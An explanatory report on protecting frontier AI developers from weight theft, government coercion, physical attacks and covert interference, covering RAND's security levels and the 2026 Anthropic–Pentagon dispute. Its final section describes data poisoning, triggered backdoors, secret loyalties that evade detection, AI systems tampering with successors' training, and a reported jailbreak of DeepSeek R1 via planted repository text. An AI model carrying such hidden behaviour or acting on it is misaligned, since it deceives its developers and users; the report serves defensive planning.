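# Planning for adversarial pressure, sabotage and insider influence at frontier AI developers

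## What a frontier AI developer has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It owns things that other people would like to copy, damage or control, and some of those people have the resources of a state. Planning for adversarial pressure means deciding in advance how the company would notice an attempt and respond to it. This work draws on information security, counter-intelligence and forecasting, and it starts with a list of what the company has to protect and from whom.

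### The inventory

Model weights are usually the first asset listed for protection. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks. Using a stolen copy costs far less. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief could also train away the model's safety behaviour, and nobody would be monitoring how it was used.

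The next asset to protect is knowledge of the methods that make training cheaper or models better. Training data also needs protection, but developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so tampering can be a bigger worry than secrecy. Developers have to protect the deployment too, which is a model in use together with its instructions, serving computers, updates and contract terms. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on developers' security, adds models kept for internal use, including versions without safeguards that staff use for safety tests.

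A frontier AI developer also has to protect its ability to keep its service running for the customers who depend on it, and its freedom to decide how its models are used. A government can limit that freedom by forcing the developer to drop a restriction on use, which doesn't require access to the developer's servers.

Security engineers sort the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when an outsider copies the weights. Integrity fails when somebody slips doctored documents into the training data and the finished model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Hidden behaviour set off by a trigger like this is called a backdoor. Availability fails when an attacker cuts the power to a data centre and a hospital that relies on the model gets no answers. The freedom to decide fits none of these headings, because the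 company's directors can be acting under threat even when every file is secret, intact and reachable.

### Actors and channels

Rival companies want capability for less than it costs to build. In September 2026 three American agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of getting it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the companies sent millions of requests to American models and collected billions of tokens. The requests came through pools of paid accounts and a grey market of resellers that hid the country of origin, so the companies did not have to break in. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government likely knew. They have a stake in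 the contest, but if they are right, a developer cannot draw a firm line between a foreign rival and a foreign state.

Foreign states may want to sabotage an AI developer as well as steal from it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage becomes more attractive once AI systems do much of AI research. A developer that loses a few weeks at that point might never catch up, and a state whose own models are just as good has less reason to steal. This argument is based on incentives, and no known case supports it.

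A developer's home government is hard to classify as a threat because it is also the developer's protector, regulator and customer. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign attacker working in secret, but it warns that companies will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. Criminals mostly want money. Lone attackers range from hobbyist hackers to people with a grievance. Insiders are people with authorised access, including contractors and executives, and they may misuse it willingly, under pressure or without knowing it.

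These actors can use three channels: coercion, covert interference and insiders. Coercion is an open or private threat of harm meant to make the developer change a decision. Covert interference is hidden action that alters, degrades or takes control of the developer's models, data or infrastructure. It includes sabotage, which is deliberate damage to performance or reliability, often disguised as an accident. Theft helps with all three because, as Thiergart points out, stolen research secrets make sabotage better informed.

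An invented case shows how the channels combine. A developer refuses to let a foreign ministry use its model for surveillance. A ministry officer learns that an engineer on the serving team has parents in the country, and politely asks him for a diagram of the system that sends out updates. The ministry's hackers use the diagram to slip a small change into one update. For three weeks the model gives slow and faulty answers to the developer's largest customer, which threatens to leave. An envoy then offers a contract big enough to cover the loss if the developer drops its surveillance ban, and mentions that the developer's local office will need a new licence in the spring. The engineer's manager notices that he is sleeping badly, the operations team sees a bad release, and the sales staff see a difficult negotiation, but nobody will recognise an attack unless they compare notes.

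### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Stopping a hobbyist and stopping an intelligence agency require very different defences, and companies had no shared way to say which of them a given defence would stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale that most of the field now uses. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies to define five categories of attackers' operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level includes everything in the levels below it.

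| Capacity | The operation | Typical operators | What the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: standard security products, multifactor login |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
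| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state backing | Leading state groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: limits on output rate built into hardware, four independent layers |
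| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5: weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each category describes a kind of operation, and one state can mount several kinds. The top cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The threat a developer faces from such a state therefore depends on how highly the state ranks it as a target, and releasing a better model can raise that ranking. Higher security levels also come with weaker assurances. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

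The levels are based on a catalogue of 38 attack vectors, each a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from guessed passwords and forgotten spare copies to armed break-ins and military takeover. The human-intelligence category includes bribes, extortion and "candidate placement", or getting an agent hired. The experts scored how feasible each technique is for attackers of each capacity. For example, according to RAND's press release (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while a top state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

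Such a score applies to one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so five attempts at 20 per cent each give about a 67 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something, but more attempts still raise the odds. A developer that many people dislike may face many attempts, so it should not be reassured by a low score.

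The scores are pooled expert opinion, and too few attacks are on record to check them. The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about strong ones. Some thought SL3 would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND expected its figures to err on the low side because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

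For planning, the narrow scope matters more than the uncertainty. The researchers deliberately covered only the theft of weights, not integrity or availability. The catalogue includes extortion only as a way to reach the weights, not as a way to change company policy. An SL3 rating therefore doesn't show how a developer would cope with a corrupted training run or a threat from a minister.

### From weights to research insights

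*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to research knowledge. It keeps the same five classes of attacker and adds a second set of security levels, for insights, to the levels for weights. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

Insights here are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight doesn't give the thief a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who obtained this method before it was published could have improved every model they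 trained afterwards, but would also have needed chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang could use stolen weights directly, but its main use for a stolen training recipe would be to sell it to a better-equipped buyer.

Insights are much harder to contain than weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and security staff can keep them on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves. An insight may be a few lines of code or one spoken sentence, and copies of it sit on laptops, in chat messages and in people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop remarked that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The catalogue therefore grows to 44 attack vectors, six of which are specific to insights: former employees, coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance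 from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a deployed model gives insights away. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people. They rated several routes, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only part of the whole. At level 2, this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work only with the team that needs it. Level 3 introduces formal compartments with access lists, and level 4 separates them cryptographically. At level 5, nobody can work in more than one of the top compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and staff might have to live on site. Compartmentalisation does serious harm to research, because researchers often get their results by combining ideas from different areas. The experts did not dispute this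 harm or the need for compartments, but they disagreed about whether the need justified the harm.

### Where developers stood in 2026

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and starting on SL3, with some far behind. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3 and credited Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, citing two unnamed people, that placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the claim.

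None of these estimates is a published audit. They agree, but they may not be independent, because the field is small and its members talk to one another. It is also somewhat unclear what "at SL3" meant before August 2026, when RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the level into 262 specific controls, which a company could put in place within six to 12 months. Ratings from the spring must rest on the looser 2024 description. The public evidence supports nothing more precise than "roughly SL3, perhaps a little less".

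According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. Less serious security failures do not require a state attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor.

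SL5, the top of the scale, is closer to being achievable than it was in 2024, when RAND's researchers wrote that reaching it was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running finished models, which engineers could build now from proven technology. These would protect integrity as well as secrecy. They would also have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would suit an emergency service better than a chatbot with millions of users. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is part of an effort to make SL5 possible across the industry by 2028 or 2029.

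Until then, a developer has to assume that a leading state that is determined to get in can do so. The specialists behind *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion, ranking a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage as the top priority. Three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. The top ranking is easier to trust because the company does not sell deterrence by governments.

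### What a plan contains

If a determined state can get in, the company has to plan for more than prevention. It needs to know which assets it would defend first and what each kind of attacker could do to them. It also needs scenarios, some estimate of how adversaries will choose and how likely each scenario is, and measures that fit the budget. It needs warning signs, which are observations that staff agree in advance would make one scenario more likely than another, and decision rules, which are commitments about who does what when a stated condition is met. In the invented case, a useful rule would have been to report any unexplained fault affecting a major customer within a day to one person who also hears about pressure on staff and unusual government demands. The company also has to test all of these preparations before an adversary does.

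Planners have to distinguish scenarios from forecasts. A scenario is a sequence of events that a company uses to test its plan, while a forecast gives the probability of an outcome that someone can check later. The story of the ministry and the engineer is a scenario and would make a poor forecast. If each of its four steps (the engineer gives in, the altered update goes out, the customer threatens to leave, the envoy makes his offer) has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 6 per cent chance. Every extra detail lowers that further, even though details make a story feel more believable. The story is still worth rehearsing because it shows that three departments do not talk to each other, a weakness that would hurt the company in many other scenarios too. A company that took the story for a forecast might spend its whole budget on guarding the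 update system, and the ministry would see this and get in another way.

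## Preparing for open coercion: governments, threats and physical attack

Coercion is easier to notice than sabotage or a planted employee, because the adversary has to tell the company what it wants. But the company usually has little time to decide whether to give in, perhaps a few days, and without a plan it will spend that time working out who has the authority to answer.

### How coercion works

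A coercer makes a demand, attaches a threat and usually sets a deadline, and the target compares giving in with its alternatives. Suppose that if the company refuses, the coercer has a probability *p* of carrying out the threat, which would cause harm *H*. Giving in means a loss of *C* and leaves a probability *q* of suffering the harm anyway, because the coercer may break its word or return with a new demand. A company that wants to minimize its expected losses should give in only if *C* + *qH* < *pH*, or equivalently *C* < (*p* − *q*)*H*.

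Suppose a coercer threatens an action that would cost the company $500 million, and is 80 per cent likely to carry it out if the company refuses and 20 per cent likely if it concedes. Conceding makes sense if it costs less than $300 million. If conceding would teach the coercer that pressure works, and so raise the 20 per cent to 70 per cent, it makes sense only if it costs less than $50 million.

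Nobody can measure these quantities well, and some losses, such as the death of an employee, should not be given a monetary value. Estimating *p* also requires forecasting what a government or an attacker will do next, which is hard. But the formula helps identify what each side will try to change. A developer can lower *H* by finding other customers or other sources of computing, and it can lower *p* by making the threat unlawful or harder to carry out. Most of this takes months, so a coercer has good reason to set a short deadline. The coercer has alternatives too, and a ministry that can buy from a rival developer loses little by punishing the one that refused.

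### Anthropic's refusal and the two designations

The fullest public record of such pressure comes from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The dispute involved a demand, a threat and a deadline, so it is an example of open coercion whichever side was right.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together closely. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report in the conservative outlet RedState, Anthropic's terms allowed weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic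 refused only mass surveillance inside the United States and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes".

The dispute reached a crisis after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Defence officials then began to question whether Claude would work as expected during an operation. Press reports that Anthropic later submitted to the court identified the overseas operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

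In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until a Friday to comply. If it refused, it would lose a $200 million contract and might face further penalties, including being labelled a "supply-chain risk", according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The government normally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. They were still just as useful as threats, because Anthropic had to prepare for both.

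Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he wrote, as quoted by the Free Press Journal, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Hegseth ordered the designation, and President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company. Formal notice followed on 4 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

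The Pentagon had used two laws, the defence procurement statute 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary order against the government, but on 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply.

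### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it proper notice and a chance to respond, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. She found that Anthropic had no back-door access to models running in national-security systems, and that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of the company. The government was still free to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed, but Lin objected to the measures that went beyond changing suppliers. She also ruled against orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

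On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies malice when read alongside the other terms in the list. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but answered that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is deliberately manipulating how it functions, whatever its reasons.

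The majority saw no conflict with Lin's decision, because the law in her case refers to an "adversary", while FASCSA refers to "any person". The two courts' views of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was retaliating for what Anthropic had said. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

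Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, for the legal news service Law360). Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and on 2 December the same court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026) in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*.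 Anthropic's petition still appeared to be pending in early December.

The pressure continued in the meantime. The morning after Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to the repost in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed this figure, and the listing still raised $81.3 billion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The harm may have been large, but Anthropic clearly had enough other customers to survive it. A smaller developer that earned half its income from one government would have had to weigh the risk of losing that business very differently.

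### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier, and NSPM-11

An army that plans an operation around a model needs to know that the supplier will not change or withhold it halfway through. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions it considered authorised and necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates. They also cited past refusals, which Anthropic had since fixed.

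There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but cannot remove a software company's board. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. The institute, responding to Lin's ruling, quoted him as saying that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

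However, Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. Lin found Claude no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. She also noted that officials kept talking with Anthropic about sensitive uses for Mythos, its newer model. This is some evidence that they didn't really fear sabotage, although a department without a ready replacement might keep using a supplier it distrusts. Michael's account doesn't help the Pentagon's case much, because he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, which RedState lists as a permitted use.

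The worry about dependence seems reasonable to the extent that it applies to any closed model, so it does not explain why Anthropic got the label while OpenAI and Google, which also train their own models, got the work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the majority's reading could reach much further, for instance to a cloud provider that says it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Any developer that supplies the US government with a model trained to refuse some requests should assume that the same argument could be used against it.

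In June, between the first rulings and the final ones, Trump turned fear of suppliers into policy. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), national-security agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company is able to block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum also orders faster purchasing from several suppliers at once, which gives the government better alternatives in any later dispute.

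If an agency reads the word "capability" in the clause strictly, a promise not to switch the model off would probably not satisfy it. The developer might have to hand over a fixed version and let the government approve every update. That would address the fear of a change in mid-operation, but it would slow repairs when somebody finds a fault. It also would not settle what happens when a model refuses a task because of training that the government knew about when it bought the model.

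The memorandum also does not settle who decides which uses are lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, raises this question in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* and wants Congress to answer it. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, dismisses its assurances on rights as "lip service". A developer that accepts the government's terms in full would have to rely on officials' own reading of the law.

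NSPM-11 also offers willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better security for their data centres. A developer that accepts this help should work out beforehand which services it could replace if a dispute cut them off.

### Drones and a firebomb

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at the start of March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes the damage. The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used on the fires ruined more equipment. Banking apps and company systems in the region went down while Amazon helped customers move their data to other continents. More than six months later, both sites were still mostly offline. Over 130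 computing services remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each.

The strikes were retaliation, and nothing suggests that Iran made any demand of Amazon first. But the strikes made later threats easier to believe. In the spring Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies it accused of helping the attacks on Iran, naming Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia. One internet analyst compared the data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two is enough to scare off the rest. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge complex planned for Abu Dhabi, but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that it had still not signed a lease. The war is an obvious possible reason, though OpenAI has not given one.

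A company in this position has little to concede. Iran was angry about a war that Amazon could not end, so giving in would hardly have lowered the risk (in the formula, *q* was almost as high as *p*). AI developers are also more exposed than Amazon was. Their data centres tend to be far larger than the ones Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion in servers and infrastructure.

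The same is true of a lone attacker, for different reasons. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The charges appear in the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), which does not name the victim or the company. According to the complaint, a 20-year-old travelled from Texas to kill the chief executive, threw the firebomb, and then went to the company's headquarters, where he struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses for several of them. These are allegations, and the accused is presumed innocent unless convicted.

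The document ended with a letter telling the chief executive that, if he lived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. This is roughly a demand, but it has no terms or deadline, so nobody could negotiate over it. Even if a company gave such a person what he wanted, the deal would not bind the next attacker, so the only sensible response is to protect against attacks.

### Settling the answer before the demand comes

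A developer's written limits on use cover what customers may not do with its models and who interprets the wording. The term "mass surveillance" needs a definition and worked examples, or each side will supply its own during a dispute. With clear limits, the company can answer a minister within a day. The drawback is lost business, as Anthropic found.

A developer's limits can also be used as evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A developer could put its limits only in the contract and leave them out of training, which might give a court less to call manipulation. But it would then have to trust the customer to comply, and it might still be labeled a supply chain risk, since the majority also counted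 the mere possibility of updates against Anthropic.

The company also has to decide whether to refuse in public. A public refusal raises *C*, what the company loses by giving in, because staff, customers and other governments will remember any retreat. This can help, since a coercer who sees that the company cannot easily back down may stop pushing. But publicity also makes it harder for officials to back down. After Amodei's statement and Hegseth's directive, either man would have had to reverse himself in front of the whole industry to reach a compromise. In court, Anthropic's public criticism of the government was the basis of its victory in California but did not help it in Washington. A developer would probably do better to refuse privately first, keep a dated record, and go public only once it has decided to accept the full penalty.

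The plan should name the few people who are allowed to make concessions, and a deputy for each. Everyone else should pass demands on to them and promise nothing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly advises contractors caught up in the Anthropic dispute to route their dealings with the government about it through staff who know the matter well. This arrangement takes up senior people's time and slows ordinary negotiations. It fails if a sales manager with a target to meet quietly offers an exception, or if the named people can't be reached on the day of the deadline. An attacker who learns the names will also know whom to threaten, so the company should publish the rule but keep the names confidential.

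Lawyers can draft most of the court papers in advance. Anthropic filed its two challenges five days after formal notice and its emergency motion in Washington two days later. Useful documents include a draft challenge under each law the government might use, figures for the harm a ban would do, and sworn statements from engineers about what the company can and cannot change after delivery. Such evidence mattered in San Francisco, where Lin accepted that Anthropic had no back-door access. Knowing possible allies also helps. Within about two weeks, retired military officers, former judges, trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google had offered briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. The main drawback is that lawyers and engineers spend hours preparing for cases that may never come up.

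Good legal papers cannot guarantee a good result or produce one quickly. Anthropic got its first order from Judge Lin 22 days after formal notice, but the FASCSA ban stayed in force through almost seven months of litigation in Washington, and the court then upheld it. Judges also defer more to the government in wartime, and if the government can act under two laws, it needs to win under only one.

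### Making refusal affordable

A ban on the developer also hurts its customers. American contractors under FASCSA rules may have to find every use of Anthropic's models in their government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Exit terms agreed at signing would give customers a notice period, help with moving their data, a substitute model they have already tried, and continued service in the meantime. Large customers need a long notice period. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its switch to other suppliers, and the deadline for removing all Anthropic software was 29 September, nearly seven months after the formal notice.

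The drawback of exit terms is that customers who can leave easily after a ban can also leave easily after a price rise. They also weaken the developer's bargaining position, because a government that can easily switch suppliers loses little by punishing a refusal. A developer that responded by making its model hard to replace would only confirm the fear behind NSPM-11.

Spare computing capacity elsewhere makes a developer less dependent on any one site, just as exit terms make it less dependent on any one customer. A computer scientist interviewed in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, said that the cheapest protection is to keep copies of data in a different region. Companies often keep them nearby instead because moving data over short distances costs less. The March strikes hit sites in two countries at once, which shows the danger of keeping copies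 close together.

An AI developer needs backup chips to run its model as well as copies of its files. At $50 billion a gigawatt, a 100-megawatt reserve would cost about $5 billion, and few companies will leave that much equipment idle. A more realistic plan is to use the reserve for research in normal times and decide beforehand which customers keep their service in an emergency, with hospitals ahead of free users, for example. Every extra site that holds the model weights is another place they could be stolen. A reserve abroad offers little protection against the home government, whose orders bind the company's management wherever the computers are.

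Bunkers are the expensive alternative. The owner of a company that sells them told Jones that building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the price above ground, and takes over three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. He has a commercial interest in bunkers, but his estimate makes them less appealing to buyers. A site in a bunker also still depends on a supply of power and cooling.

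### Protecting staff

Office guards would not have protected Altman's home, so a protection plan has to cover homes, travel and families, starting with people named in threats. The plan includes getting home addresses removed from public websites, having a contact at the local police, and keeping someone on duty day and night to receive reports. This costs the company money and reduces its executives' privacy. The usual weakness is that the plan covers executives but not engineers with access to the weights or the update system. Private pressure on these engineers is part of the wider insider problem, but the company should make it easy for them to report it without blame.

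A duress procedure is for an employee who is being threatened at that moment. The employee uses an agreed phrase that sounds ordinary, or a second password that seems to work, and the security team freezes that person's access and calls the police. It works best with a rule that no one person can release weights, send out an update or sign away a limit on use. A kidnapper then gains little by threatening any single employee, provided that he knows about the rule and believes it. If he doesn't, the employee may be in more danger for being unable to comply, so the system should be able to appear to make progress while it stalls. Staff forget code phrases, especially when frightened, so the company has to practise the procedure often. Somebody will also set off the alarm by accident, and the company has to treat false alarms kindly enough that staff still dare to use it.

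## Preparing for covert interference with models, data and infrastructure

A saboteur makes no demands, so a developer may keep selling a damaged model for months without knowing anyone has attacked it. To prepare, the developer has to work out where somebody could tamper with a model, what its staff would notice, and which records they would need to find and undo the damage.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The paper was written for the US government, but most of its analysis also applies to developers.

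### From degraded performance to secret loyalties

Sabotage is the cruder kind of interference. The attacker poisons the training data with harmful examples so that the model reasons less well, works less reliably or needs more computing power for each answer. Standard tests and performance monitoring usually detect this.

The mildest form of subversion is political bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party in everything a model writes. Because the bias is always present, evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking sensitive questions. Removing it is harder, since nobody can easily trace it to particular examples among trillions of words of training data, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

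A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. For example, a coding model could write sound programs for everyone except one government's contractors, whom it has learned to recognise by their naming habits. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests. A model with one would pursue those interests in many situations, without needing a trigger, and adapt its behaviour to escape detection.

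Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and independence needed for a secret loyalty, but a developer should reassess this for every new model. They think the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty lies mostly in how capable the model is, so a poisoning technique that gives a weak model a simple bias might teach a stronger one to scheme.

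One assessment ranks states as the most likely attackers. They have the money and skills, and they have attacked nuclear and industrial control systems before, although being discovered would harm their diplomatic relations. Insiders come next because they already have access. Terrorist groups are about as likely as insiders to try but less likely to succeed, since most could manage only crude poisoning of public data. Criminals can make more money from ransomware or stolen weights than from sabotage. The assessment also includes AI systems that develop their own goals and might tamper with the training of their successors. All of this is expert judgement, and there are too few known incidents to test it.

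### Where an attacker could get in

The table covers a model's stages from data collection to later updates. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training then turns it into a useful assistant.

| Stage | What a hidden attacker could change | Access needed | What the developer would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Public web pages and code that the developer is likely to gather | None inside the company | Almost nothing |
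| Filtering | The programs that remove suspect data | Internal systems | Bad test samples that the filter used to catch now get through |
| Pre-training | The training code, or the weights themselves | Internal systems | A slow run, or a sudden rise in errors |
| Post-training | The examples and ratings that shape the model's behaviour | Usually an insider or a hacked staff account | Normal test results, unless a tester hits on the trigger |
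| Serving | The weights on the servers, or the model's standing instructions | The deployment system | A mismatch with the approved version, if anybody compares them |
| Updates | The contents of a new release | The release system | The same mismatch, or a release that nobody remembers approving |

An outsider who poisons public data cannot tell whether the developer will collect the documents, keep them after filtering, or train on them in a way that has the intended effect. The attack may still work. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get past the model's safety training. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote, not independent evidence.

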